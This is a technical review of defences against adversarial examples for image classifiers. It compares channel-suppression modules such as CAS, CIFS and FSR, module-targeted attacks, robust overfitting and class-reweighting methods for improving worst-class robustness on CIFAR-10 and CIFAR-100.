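With adversarial training, CAS raises accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.4 points and also improves clean accuracy. The NAttack figures are much harder to believe. Bai and colleagues attribute them to the attack's objective, the gap between class scores, which CAS enlarges. But at the last checkpoint, the network classified only 44.74% of images correctly under AutoAttack. Its 83.32% accuracy under NAttack therefore shows that NAttack works badly on this network, not that the network resists gradient-free attacks in general.

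CAS also gains less under AutoAttack than under PGD. At the best checkpoint, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 46.58% to 47.40% with adversarial training and from 48.28% to 48.40% with TRADES. The largest gain, with MART, was 1.4 points. CAS had a clearer advantage under the Margin Decomposition attack, which is designed for networks with unbalanced gradients. Accuracy under that attack was 43.35% with adversarial training and at least 46.27% with CAS.

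To test whether the suppression itself mattered, Bai and colleagues trained a network with the extra classifier and its loss but without the rescaling. It scored 44.20% under PGD-20, below both plain adversarial training and full CAS, so the extra classifier alone doesn't explain the gain. But the comparison can't show whether rescaling makes the network more robust or only harder to attack, because removing the rescaling would undo either effect.

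The CAS module worked best in the last of the network's four blocks. Placing it in the second block lowered PGD-20 accuracy to 40.26%, probably because the module's classifier cannot estimate channel importance well from such early features.

### Aiming the attack at the module

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, retrained CAS as a competitor to their own method and gave the attacker more freedom. Their attack maximises a weighted average of the two losses:

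$$\ell_{\mathrm{attack}} = \frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\ell_{\mathrm{final}} + \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\,\ell_{\mathrm{modules}}$$

With $\beta = 0$ the attacker ignores the modules, and with an infinite $\beta$ only the modules count. Yan and colleagues tried seven values, attacked each module separately as well, and kept the lowest accuracy for each type of attack. Their results for CAS on a ResNet-18, with a clean accuracy of 86.73%, include these:

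| Network and aim of the attack | PGD-20 | Carlini-Wagner | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS, final output only ($\beta = 0$) | 88.45% | 88.52% | 88.24% |
| CAS, both losses ($\beta = 1$) | 52.86% | 62.34% | 56.02% |
| CAS, both losses ($\beta = 2$) | 49.76% | 54.94% | 50.62% |
| CAS, both modules only | 47.06% | 48.31% | 46.55% |
| CAS, first module only | 45.29% | 44.18% | 43.22% |
| Plain adversarial training | 46.62% | 45.95% | 44.72% |

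At $\beta = 2$, CAS beats plain adversarial training by 3.1 points under PGD-20 and by 9 points under Carlini-Wagner. Bai and colleagues reported smaller gains of 2.4 and 4.4 points, so the retrained network does not seem to be weaker than theirs. When the attack concentrates on the first module, CAS falls 1.5 points below plain adversarial training under PGD-100.

Two other results suggest gradient masking. When the attacker ignores the modules, accuracy is higher on the attacked images than on the clean ones. At $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, the 100-step attack does less damage than the 20-step attack, although more steps should make an attack stronger.

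The design of CAS probably explains this. The module picks one set of weights according to its predicted class. A tiny change to the image almost never alters that prediction, so the gradient of the final loss is computed as if the chosen weights were fixed. PGD therefore gets no information about how to make the module choose the wrong class, which would do the most damage. An attack on the module's own classifier targets that choice directly. NAttack may have failed for a similar reason, since small random changes would seldom flip the choice.

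The re-test is limited because Yan and colleagues stood to benefit from a low score for CAS, and their network apparently contained two CAS modules, whereas Bai and colleagues used one for their ResNet-18 results. On a wider network, WideResNet-28-10, Yan and colleagues found 47.25% for CAS and 47.08% for plain training under PGD-100. The safest reading is that CAS adds no robustness against an attacker who knows about the module. It is unclear whether CAS makes a network slightly worse.

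### CIFS: ranking channels by their effect on the answer

Yan and colleagues also object that CAS may not suppress the channels that cause the errors. Their method, Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS), uses a gradient to define these channels. A channel is positively relevant to a class if raising its value raises that class's logit, and negatively relevant if raising it leaves the logit unchanged or lowers it. Just before the last layer, a channel's relevance is its weight for the class.

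Yan and colleagues sorted the 512 channels of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 by their relevance to each class. Attacked images still activated about 150 channels at the negative end far more than clean images did. The most active channels tended to be the most relevant ones for "automobile", which had 69.0% robust accuracy under PGD-20, but not for "cat", which had 16.7%. The researchers therefore wanted to suppress the negative channels and make the activity of the others follow their relevance.

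CIFS does this in three steps at each layer $l$ where it is installed:

1. A small probe network $A$ makes a provisional prediction from the layer's channels $z$.
2. The module takes the $k$ largest logits of this prediction, usually two, and computes how their sum would change if a whole channel rose by the same amount everywhere. This gives the relevance $g_c$ of each channel.
3. A function turns each relevance into a multiplier $m_c$ that is never negative, and the module multiplies the channel by it.

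With $\delta_c$ as the amount added to channel $c$, the relevance is

$$g_c = \frac{\partial}{\partial \delta_c} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-}k} A(z+\delta)_i \;\Big|_{\delta=0}$$

The probe stands in for the rest of the network because using the network's own final prediction would require gradients of gradients during training, which Yan and colleagues expected to make training unstable. The probe trains alongside the network, with a loss like that of CAS. During training, the true class replaces the probe's top prediction.

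The function that converts relevances into multipliers determines how sharply CIFS selects channels. For three channels with hypothetical relevances of −1, 0 and 2, a steep sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-10g})$, gives multipliers of almost 0, 0.5 and almost 1, so it mainly switches off the negative channel. A softmax, whose multipliers must sum to 1, gives about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. Accuracy under the PGD-20 attack was 46.64% without CIFS, 49.87% with the sigmoid and 51.23% with the softmax. The softmax network relied on a few channels and left most of the others almost inactive.

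Using two logits instead of one was important. Under PGD-20, the plain network ranks the true class first for 46.62% of images and first or second for 71.71%. A fooled probe therefore often still ranks the true class second, and the module keeps the channels that support it. With only the top logit, CIFS scored 47.24% whether the attack targeted the probes or the combined loss. An image that fooled the probes also fooled the network. CAS similarly relies on a single predicted class, which helps explain why an attack on its module worked so well.

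CIFS does not collapse as CAS does when an attacker targets its modules. Under PGD-100 its accuracy stays between 48.70% and 49.94% for every mixture of the two losses, and attacks on a single module do even less damage. But all these attacks try to make the probe's answer wrong, and CIFS can still classify an image correctly if the probe ranks the true class second. Yan and colleagues do not report an attack that tries to push the true class out of the probe's top two, which would target the multipliers more directly.

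### How much of the CIFS gain is robust overfitting?

The main result for CIFS is a rise from 44.72% to 48.70% under PGD-100, and it comes from the last checkpoint. Robust overfitting had by then already cost the plain network almost five points. Yan and colleagues give the best checkpoints in their appendix, and these change the picture:

| Network under PGD-100 | Plain, last | CIFS, last | Plain, best | CIFS, best |
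|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 44.72% | 48.70% | 49.47% | 49.76% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 47.08% | 51.51% | 54.17% | 52.03% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN (house numbers) | 45.81% | 47.49% | 47.59% | 48.36% |

The gain on the ResNet-18 shrinks from 4.0 points to 0.3, well within sampling error. On the wider network, a gain of 4.4 points becomes a loss of 2.1. (The paper's running text gives 48.74% for the wider network with CIFS, but that is a ResNet-18 figure. The table above uses the value from the conference slides.) A plain ResNet-18, without the added module, would have been more robust than CIFS at its last checkpoint if training had stopped at the right moment.

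Yan and colleagues argue that networks should be compared at the last checkpoint, because networks trained for too long overfit. They present the stability of CIFS as a benefit in itself, which it is for a developer who can't set aside images to decide when to stop training. The best checkpoint is a better test of whether suppressing negative channels makes a network more robust, and the result there depends on the network. Yan and colleagues suggest that CIFS reduces the wider network's capacity by suppressing channels. That would fit both findings, since a network with less capacity often overfits less but may also reach a lower peak robustness.

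CIFS gains more under some other attacks. At the best checkpoint on the ResNet-18, it gains 1.3 points under PGD-20 and 1.7 under Carlini-Wagner, while clean accuracy falls by 1.2 points. Both attacks are weaker here than PGD-100, so the PGD-100 gain matters most, and it is the smallest of the three.

The effect of CIFS also depends on the training method. With friendly adversarial training, which begins with weaker adversarial examples and moves to stronger ones, CIFS raised PGD-100 accuracy from 45.35% to 49.52% at the last checkpoint. With TRADES it lowered accuracy from 48.83% to 43.65%, and Yan and colleagues do not explain why. Plain TRADES matched CIFS with adversarial training, so changing the loss function alone would have achieved the same improvement.

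Yan and colleagues' "AutoAttack" results use only two of its four attacks, one self-adjusting PGD and Square Attack, on 2,000 test images. At the last checkpoint, accuracy under these attacks was 44.00% for plain training, 42.70% for CAS and 46.20% for CIFS. The 2.2-point advantage of CIFS over plain training amounts to 44 images, and each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. This comparison, too, uses an overfitted baseline.

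### Repairing activations instead of discarding them

CAS and CIFS are both based on the assumption that suspect channels should be suppressed. Kim, Cho and colleagues question this in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), because an activation that an attack has distorted may still carry information about the true class. Their method, FSR, tries to recover that information. It also works at a finer scale, scoring every position within every channel, so it can treat one part of a channel as unreliable and keep the rest.

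In the separation stage, a small convolutional network assigns each activation a robustness score $r$. At test time the resulting mask reduces to a steep but smooth function,

$$m = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r/\tau}}$$

with $\tau = 0.1$. A score of 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.99, and a score of −0.5 gives 0.01. During training, random noise in this formula makes the division less predictable. The mask splits the features $f$ into a trusted part $f^+ = m f$ and a suspect part $f^- = (1-m)f$.

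The recalibration stage passes the suspect part through a second small network $R$ and adds the result, so the features that continue through the classifier are

$$\tilde f = f^+ + \big[f^- + (1-m)\,R(f^-)\big]$$

Kim and colleagues use an auxiliary classifier to train both the split and the repair. One loss is low when the classifier predicts the true class from the trusted part and the highest-scoring wrong class from the suspect part. The other is low when it predicts the true class from the repaired suspect part. Both losses are added to the ordinary adversarial training loss.

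An experiment tested whether the two halves of the trained module do what their names suggest. When only the trusted part continued through a ResNet-18, the network correctly classified 45.82% of CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack. Accuracy was 28.39% with the suspect part alone and 44.52% with the repaired suspect part. So the suspect activations held some information about the true class even before the repair, and considerably more could be used after it.

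Kim and colleagues then compared FSR with CAS, CIFS and an older method, Feature Denoising, which filters disturbances out of the channels. All the networks are ResNet-18s adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. In the "combined" column, an image counts as robust only if it withstands all four attacks: a single-step attack, PGD-20, PGD-100 and Carlini-Wagner.

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | Carlini-Wagner | Combined | AutoAttack |
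|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.02% | 48.22% | 47.38% | 45.51% | 44.11% |
| Feature Denoising | 85.14% | 48.54% | 47.72% | 45.82% | 44.57% |
| CAS | 85.78% | 50.42% | 53.47% | 46.46% | 44.23% |
| CIFS | 79.87% | 49.80% | 49.89% | 47.26% | 43.94% |
| FSR | 81.46% | 52.47% | 49.44% | 48.34% | 46.41% |

CAS gains 6.1 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack but only 0.1 under AutoAttack. CIFS does slightly worse than plain training under AutoAttack and loses five points of clean accuracy. FSR is the only one of the three newer methods with a clear gain under AutoAttack, 2.3 points, but it loses 3.6 points of clean accuracy.

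Results with other training methods suggest that, despite that loss, FSR does more than exchange clean accuracy for robustness. With TRADES, FSR gained 1.6 points under AutoAttack and lost 1.8 on clean images. A simple exchange can't explain the result with MART, where FSR gained 2.3 points under AutoAttack and clean accuracy also rose, from 82.73% to 83.28%.

Three teams have now tested some of these methods with AutoAttack or part of it, all on a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10:

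| Tested by | Plain | CAS | CIFS | FSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, best checkpoint | 46.58% | 47.40% | – | – |
| Bai and colleagues, last checkpoint | 41.90% | 44.74% | – | – |
| Yan and colleagues, last checkpoint, two attacks, 2,000 images | 44.00% | 42.70% | 46.20% | – |
| Kim and colleagues | 44.11% | 44.23% | 43.94% | 46.41% |

In every row, the testing team's own method scores best, and the advantage that one team reported for its method is absent when a rival team measures it. This need not involve bad faith, since a team usually tunes its own method more carefully, and training settings such as weight decay differ between the studies. Still, another team needs to confirm FSR's 2.3-point gain. Kim and colleagues' plain network scored 48.22% under PGD-20, whereas Yan and colleagues reached 50.64% with the same architecture at the best checkpoint, so part of the gain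 may again be protection against overfitting.

Nor does all of the gain come from finding the weak activations. Kim and colleagues removed one stage at a time, and in their supplement they replaced the learned selection with a random one:

| Version | Combined | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 45.51% | 44.11% |
| Discard the suspect activations, no repair | 47.32% | 44.96% |
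| Repair randomly selected activations | 46.77% | – |
| Repair all activations | 47.60% | 45.47% |
| Repair the suspect activations (full FSR) | 48.34% | 46.41% |

Repairing all activations, without locating the weak ones, gives 1.4 of the 2.3 points gained under AutoAttack. The module increases the parameter count by about 11%, and the extra layers and losses evidently help by themselves. Locating the suspect activations adds 0.9 points, and repairing them instead of discarding them improves the score by 1.5 points. These differences support FSR's central idea, but 0.9 points is less than two standard errors of a single score.

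The method also improved robustness on other networks and datasets, although Kim and colleagues report no AutoAttack results for these. Under the four combined attacks, the gain over adversarial training was 1.8 points for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, 1.7 points on Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), and 0.5 points on CIFAR-100.

Kim and colleagues do not report any attack aimed at the module. They checked for gradient masking in other ways, for example by confirming that accuracy falls as the budget grows and reaches zero when the budget is unlimited. CAS had passed a similar check, with accuracy under PGD-20 falling from 48.88% at the usual budget to 2.48% at four times that budget, but the attack on its module still removed the gain.

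FSR is more likely to withstand such an attack because its mask changes smoothly with the image, so the gradient of the final loss can pass through it. When Kim and colleagues replaced the smooth mask with a hard one, AutoAttack accuracy fell to 44.26%, almost the level of plain training. An attacker could still add the auxiliary classifier's loss to the final loss, as in the re-test of CAS, or try to lower the robustness scores of activations that the true class needs. Until someone tests FSR in these ways, its 2.3-point gain is an upper estimate, as MeanSparse's gains under AutoAttack turned out to be.

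### Masking channels without any training

Researchers can also add a module to a trained network, which removes differences in training from the comparison. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) start with adversarially trained networks and leave the weights unchanged. At test time, they mask the channels that matter little to the predicted class.

They first examined how attacks change channel activity in five robust CIFAR-10 networks. When a 50-step PGD attack succeeded, activity fell by an average of 33% in the channels most important to the true class and rose by 33% in those most important to the wrongly predicted class. Activity in channels unimportant to every class hardly changed. This differs somewhat from the uniform activation that Bai and colleagues described, but the two findings are compatible because a channel that one class rarely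 uses may be one that supports the wrong answer.

Kulkarni and Weng rank the channels before the last layer in one of two ways. The more direct method removes one channel at a time and measures the average drop in a class's logit over images of that class. This took 28 minutes for 512 channels. The faster method took two minutes and uses CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to find channels that respond to the images CLIP matches with the class name. For each CIFAR-10 class, they keep the top 50 channels.

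An image then passes through the network twice. The first pass gives a provisional class, and the second repeats the calculation with only that class's channels. If the provisional class is wrong, the second pass keeps the wrong channels, so the defence has the same weak point as CAS. As precautions, Kulkarni and Weng add a little random noise to the image in the first pass and use a soft weighting of the classes so that gradients can flow between the passes.

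Their evaluation is stricter than those of the training methods above. It combines nine attacks and counts an image as robust only if all nine fail. Three attack the defended network directly. The other six attack the original network and transfer the perturbations, because an image that fools the original network will often give the wrong provisional class. The results for a WideResNet-34-10 trained with a variant of TRADES show what this adds:

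| Defence at test time | AutoAttack | Worst case over nine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| Noise only | 56.19% | 56.14% |
| Random channels, with noise | 56.20% | 56.15% |
| Channels ranked by removal, no noise | 58.59% | 56.12% |
| Channels ranked by removal, with noise | 59.61% | 57.88% |

Without noise, masking gains 2.4 points under AutoAttack but nothing in the worst case. The first pass is then identical to the original network, so a perturbation that fools that network also makes the defence select the wrong channels. AutoAttack on the defended network did not reveal this, much as an attack on the final output had not revealed the weakness of CAS. With noise, a gain of 1.8 points remains. Neither noise nor random masking helps alone, so the ranking seems to contribute, but only when noise protects the provisional class.

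Kulkarni and Weng repeated the ranking for each of eleven trained networks, and the procedure raised the worst-case score every time. The gains were 0.9 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-10, 0.6 to 3.0 on CIFAR-100, and 0.6 to 0.9 on 5,000 ImageNet images. Clean accuracy changed little when they ranked channels by removal. The procedure requires a second pass through the network for every image.

None of these nine attacks is optimised against the noisy first pass alone. The transferred perturbations come from the original network without noise, and the direct attacks must work against both passes at once. An attacker could optimise against the first pass by averaging over many samples of the noise, then test the resulting perturbations on the full defence. With noise alone, the network scored 56.14% in the worst case, so perturbations that mislead this pass are about as common as those that mislead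 the original network. If they still work when the noise changes, much of the remaining 1.8 points could disappear.

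## Training experiments that give weak classes more weight

A second group of methods changes how much each class counts during training and leaves the architecture alone, whereas channel methods change how a network processes an image. Class-weighting methods address large gaps in robust accuracy between classes. In *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured an average robust accuracy of 51% under PGD-20, with 74% for the best class and 23% for the worst. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, found a similar gap, with 71.9% for ships and 21.2% for cats.

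CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of every class, so the amount of data can't explain this unevenness; some classes are harder than others. Clean accuracy also varies between classes after ordinary training, though much less. When Pethick and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained network with small perturbations, its robust accuracy was uneven too. They conclude that the unevenness comes from the dataset, not from adversarial training.

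### Finding the weak class and its rivals

A researcher can find the weak class by attacking the test images and computing robust accuracy for each class. A confusion matrix also shows which wrong labels the network gives to each class. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of attacked images of class $i$ that the network labels as $j$, so the diagonal holds the per-class robust accuracies. PGD normally succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, so it tends to push an image across the nearest boundary. Zhi and colleagues computed such a matrix and found that the errors were concentrated among cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs.

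This matters for the choice of remedy, since a class may be weak mainly because of one neighbouring class. Pethick and colleagues cite an experiment in which Tian and colleagues (2021) improved accuracy on class 3 by changing the weight of class 5. These classes are cats and dogs if the numbering starts at zero.

### Three settings to change

After identifying the weak class, a method can change that class's loss weight, perturbation budget or labels. A larger loss weight makes errors on the class add more to the loss. A larger perturbation budget means training on stronger attacks against the class, which pushes the decision boundary further from its images and closer to those of neighbouring classes. Sharper labels, which put nearly all the probability on the true class, train the classifier to give more confident answers than smooth labels do.

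Fair Robust Learning (FRL), which Xu and colleagues introduced in *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021), uses the first two. It starts from a network that is already robust and fine-tunes it. One variant changes only the loss weights and the other changes the budgets as well. The method treats clean errors separately from boundary errors, which are images that the network classifies correctly until someone attacks them. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, give a version of the budget rule:

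$$\varepsilon_k \leftarrow \varepsilon_k\, e^{\beta(\Delta_k-\gamma)}$$

Here $\Delta_k$ measures how far the boundary error of class $k$ exceeds the average. With the paper's settings of $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.04$, a class with $\Delta_k = 0.10$ has its budget multiplied by 1.13, from 8/255 to about 9/255.

CFA (Wei and colleagues, 2023) trains from scratch and uses each class's robust accuracy on validation images to set its budget and the strength of its stability term. It also averages the weights of several checkpoints, excluding those where the weakest classes perform too poorly. DAFA adjusts loss weights and budgets together to trade robustness between similar classes. If dogs are easier than cats and the network often confuses the two, cats become more robust and dogs less so, while ships are barely affected.

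### Updating the weights during training

Fixed weights can become outdated because the weakest class may change during training. Pethick and colleagues tried the simplest version, in which they trained a network, computed weights from its per-class robust accuracies, and trained again with those weights. The worst class reached 21.8% or 23.3%, depending on how strongly they applied the weights, compared with 23.5% without them.

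Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, update the weights after every epoch (one pass through the training data). WAT stands for worst-class adversarial training, and its rule comes from game theory, where a player repeatedly shifts towards the options that have paid best so far. Here the "payoff" is loss:

$$w_k^{t+1} = \frac{\exp\big(\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t} L_k^i\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t} L_j^i\big)}$$

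$L_k^i$ is the loss of class $k$ after epoch $i$, measured on validation images, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights react. The example below uses three classes, made-up losses and $\eta = 0.5$.

| | Cat | Deer | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Loss after epoch 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| New weight | 0.444 | 0.346 | 0.210 |
| Loss after epoch 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
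| Total loss so far | 3.6 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| New weight | 0.475 | 0.389 | 0.136 |

For the cat's first update, the numerator is $e^{0.5 \times 2.0} = 2.72$ and the three numerators add up to 6.12, so the cat's weight is 0.444. After the second epoch deer have the highest loss, but cats still have the largest weight because the rule uses each class's total loss so far. Small differences in loss therefore build up. With $\eta = 0.1$, a class whose loss is 0.5 higher than another's in each of 100 epochs ends up with about 148 times its weight. The actual method also gives a weight to the average loss over all classes, so part of the total weight can go to ordinary training.

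Class focused online learning (CFOL), the method of Pethick and colleagues, uses a closely related rule but changes how often the network sees each class. It draws a class at random, trains on an image of that class and updates the class's score with the resulting loss. Because the rule only observes the class it has drawn, it divides the loss by the probability of drawing it, so that rarely drawn classes do not fall behind. (The printed formula subtracts the loss, which would favour easy classes, but the text and the learned probabilities show that the method draws hard classes more often.) CFOL then mixes the learned probabilities $q_k$ with equal ones:

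$$p_k = \gamma\,\frac{1}{K} + (1-\gamma)\,q_k$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the final weights in the example would become 0.404, 0.361 and 0.235. On CIFAR-10 no class's probability can fall below 5%, which prevents the extreme weights that WAT's rule allows.

CODAT, the method of Zhi and colleagues (later work also calls it CODA), has no memory. It looks for the class weights that make the current loss as large as possible while staying within a set distance $\eta$ of equal weights. For their measure of distance, the answer is a formula:

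$$p_k = \frac{1}{K}\left(1+\sqrt{\eta}\;\frac{R_k-\bar R}{s}\right)$$

Here $R_k$ is the loss of class $k$ under attack, and $\bar R$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation over the classes. Training with these weights is the same as minimising $\bar R + \sqrt{\eta}\,s$, the average loss plus a penalty for unequal losses. With the example's first-epoch losses and $\eta = 0.1$, the weights are 0.446, 0.361 and 0.192, almost the same as WAT's.

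The formula gives a negative weight to any class whose loss lies more than $1/\sqrt{\eta}$ standard deviations below the mean, so training would reward the network for doing worse on that class. With $\eta = 0.5$ the threshold is 1.4 standard deviations, which an easy class among ten could reach.

### How much weight is too much?

Before they proposed WAT, Li and Liu trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES on CIFAR-10, testing different fixed weights for class 4, the weakest, and dividing the remainder equally among the other nine. Raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.15 increased worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1% and lowered the average by 0.09%. Raising it further to 0.25 lowered both.

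The paper does not specify whether 23.1% means percentage points or a relative change, and it uses the percent sign for both. A relative change seems more likely. The worst class scored about 25% under PGD-100 with equal weights, which would be consistent with a relative rise of that size, such as from 22% to 27%. A gain of 23.1 points would mean that the class had very low accuracy at the lower weight or did about as well at the higher weight as under the full WAT method.

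The low starting weight also makes the result look better than it is. Equal weighting would give each of the ten classes 0.10, so class 4 started at half its normal weight, 0.05. Part of the gain comes from raising it back to 0.10, and the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of going from 0.10 to 0.15.

A clearer picture of the trade-off comes from varying $\eta$ in WAT. These are the AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

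| Training | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.64% | 21.7% |
| WAT, $\eta = 0.01$ | 47.65% | 22.6% |
| WAT, $\eta = 0.05$ | 47.05% | 28.1% |
| WAT, $\eta = 0.1$ | 46.04% | 30.1% |
| WAT, $\eta = 0.5$ | 43.98% | 31.1% |

Between TRADES and $\eta = 0.05$, worst-class accuracy rises by 6.4 points and average accuracy falls by 1.6. The last step adds only one point for the worst class and lowers the average by two. CFOL shows a similar pattern. Over three training runs, plain adversarial training had an average accuracy of 51.6% under PGD-20 and a worst-class accuracy of 20.7%. A light version of CFOL ($\gamma = 0.9$) raised the worst class to 27.2% and kept the average at 51.1%, while the standard version raised the worst class to 30.8% with an average of 50.1%.

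The drop in average accuracy understates how much the stronger classes lose. At $\eta = 0.1$, WAT correctly classifies 260 fewer of the 10,000 attacked test images than TRADES. The class that was weakest under TRADES gained at least 84 images, so the other nine classes together lost at least 344, or nearly four percentage points each on average.

### Results under AutoAttack

The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The figures for WAT, CFOL, CODAT and ABSLD (Zhao and colleagues' label method) come from each method's developers, who used their own baselines. The figures for FRL, CFA and DAFA come from other teams. ABSLD builds on RSLAD, a training method in which a large robust network, the teacher, supplies the labels.

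| Method | Tested by | Baseline: average / worst | Method: average / worst | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRL | Li and Liu | TRADES: 48.64 / 21.7 | 45.94 / 26.1 | −2.70 / +4.4 |
| WAT | Li and Liu | TRADES: 48.64 / 21.7 | 46.04 / 30.1 | −2.60 / +8.4 |
| CFOL | Pethick and colleagues | Plain: 46.35 / 12.6 | 44.40 / 20.7 | −1.95 / +8.1 |
| CODAT | Zhi and colleagues | Plain: 47.01 / 18.8 | 46.57 / 32.3 | −0.44 / +13.5 |
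| CODAT | Zhi and colleagues | TRADES: 49.52 / 24.5 | 46.57 / 32.3 | −2.95 / +7.8 |
| CFA | Zhao and colleagues | TRADES: 48.17 / 25.9 | 50.37 / 26.7 | +2.20 / +0.8 |
| DAFA | Zhao and colleagues | TRADES: 48.17 / 25.9 | 48.05 / 29.0 | −0.12 / +3.1 |
| ABSLD | Zhao and colleagues | RSLAD: 51.25 / 25.5 | 50.25 / 31.0 | −1.00 / +5.5 |

Every method improves the worst class, but most lower the average across classes. The gains are larger than those of the channel methods and easier to trust, because these methods add no module that an attacker could target. CFA is unusual because it mainly improves the average. Averaging checkpoint weights often improves overall robustness, so TRADES with ordinary weight averaging would be a better baseline for CFA.

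The size of a gain depends heavily on the baseline. Three teams tested TRADES, FRL and WAT on the same architecture and dataset, with these worst-class scores under AutoAttack:

| Tested by | TRADES | FRL | WAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu | 21.7% | 26.1% | 30.1% |
| Zhi and colleagues | 24.5% | 26.4% | 30.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 25.9% | 28.1% | 29.5% |

WAT's score hardly varies, even when rival teams measure it, whereas the advantages of CAS and CIFS disappeared in rivals' tests. But WAT's gain over TRADES shrinks from 8.4 points to 3.6 because the TRADES baseline improves. WAT's reduction in the average varies less, staying between 2.2 and 2.7 points.

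One reason for the different baselines is the choice of checkpoint. Zhao and colleagues select, for every method, the checkpoint with the highest mean of average and worst-class robust accuracy. Such a choice can change how much a method appears to help. When Pethick and colleagues stopped training at the best average accuracy on held-out images, CFOL's worst-class accuracy under PGD-20 was 8.5 points higher than plain training's (32.0% against 23.5%). When they stopped both at the best worst-class accuracy, the gap was 4.0 points (32.6% against 28.6%). Changing only the stopping point raised plain training's worst-class accuracy by 5.1 points, more than half of the original gap, but lowered its average accuracy by 2.3 points.

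CFOL's AutoAttack result needs some caution for the same reason. The plain network in that test has the same clean accuracies as the plain network stopped on average accuracy, but the CFOL network appears to be the version stopped on worst-class accuracy. Its weakest class has 73.9% clean accuracy, the same as in that version, compared with 68.3% in the CFOL version stopped on average accuracy. The comparison therefore seems to give CFOL the more favourable stopping rule, and the 8.1-point gain may be too high.

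Chance differences between training runs are also large. Over the three runs, worst-class accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.2 points for CFOL and 2.5 for plain training. In Zhi and colleagues' test, CODAT leads WAT by 1.4 points, a difference of 14 test images. The ranking of the best methods is therefore uncertain, but the general advantage over plain training is not in doubt.

### Changing the labels

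Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of label smoothing by class. With a smoothing coefficient of 0.2, the label for a cat image assigns 0.8 to "cat" and spreads the remaining 0.2 over the other nine classes. They first trained a ResNet-18 with this coefficient for every class, then trained another with 0.05 for the hard classes and 0.35 for the easy ones. Accuracy under PGD attack rose from 24.2% to 30.2% on the hardest class and from 30.9% to 39.1% on the second hardest. Average accuracy under the attack rose slightly, from 52.12% to 52.36%. A smaller network, MobileNet-v2, gave similar results.

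Their full method, Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation (ABSLD), takes its labels from a robust teacher, a WideResNet-34-10, and adjusts their sharpness with a temperature $\tau$ that divides the teacher's logits. If the teacher scores "cat" 2 above "dog" and nothing else matters, the label gives "cat" a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 1, 0.98 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 2. After each epoch, every class's temperature changes by

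$$\tau_k \leftarrow \tau_k - \eta_\tau\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_j |R_j-\bar R|}$$

where $R_k$ is the loss of the network being trained on class $k$. The class furthest from the average moves by the full step, initially 0.1. Classes with above-average loss get sharper labels and the others smoother ones. The method keeps separate temperatures for clean and attacked images.

ABSLD has the highest worst-class score in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, but a teacher model helps even without class adjustment. RSLAD, which uses a teacher but no class adjustment, has an average score three points higher than TRADES. Compared with RSLAD, ABSLD's class adjustment raises the worst-class score by 5.5 points and lowers the average by one point. On MobileNet-v2, it raises the worst-class score by 6.4 points and lowers the average by two.

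Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the improvement carries over to new images. They compared each class's loss on training and new images after 200 and 300 epochs, and the gap was smaller with adjusted labels than with adjusted weights in every class. This makes sense, since a heavily weighted class has no more images than before and the network can memorise them, while smoother labels generally reduce overfitting. The risk of overfitting may also explain why WAT computes its weights on validation images, 300 per class taken from the training set. CODAT uses training losses, which robust overfitting can make misleadingly low.

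### More classes, fewer images

The results on CIFAR-100 are much weaker. The dataset has 100 classes with 500 training images and 100 test images each, so one test image changes a class's accuracy by one percentage point. Pethick and colleagues found that worst-class accuracy under PGD-20 was 0% after plain training and 4% after CFOL, a difference of four images, while average robust accuracy fell from 28.2% to 25.2%. Zhi and colleagues report worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack of 1% for plain training and 2% for CODAT.

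Zhao and colleagues use the mean of the ten worst classes, which is a steadier measure. Their AutoAttack results are:

| Method | ResNet-18: average / ten worst | MobileNet-v2: average / ten worst |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 23.55% / 3.2% | 24.39% / 3.2% |
| FRL | 21.10% / 2.8% | 23.28% / 2.7% |
| WAT | 17.52% / 3.8% | 17.96% / 3.5% |
| DAFA | 25.20% / 4.0% | 21.78% / 2.3% |
| CFA | 25.83% / 4.9% | 23.78% / 3.2% |
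| RSLAD | 26.46% / 3.7% | 26.32% / 3.3% |
| ABSLD | 25.39% / 5.6% | 24.57% / 6.7% |

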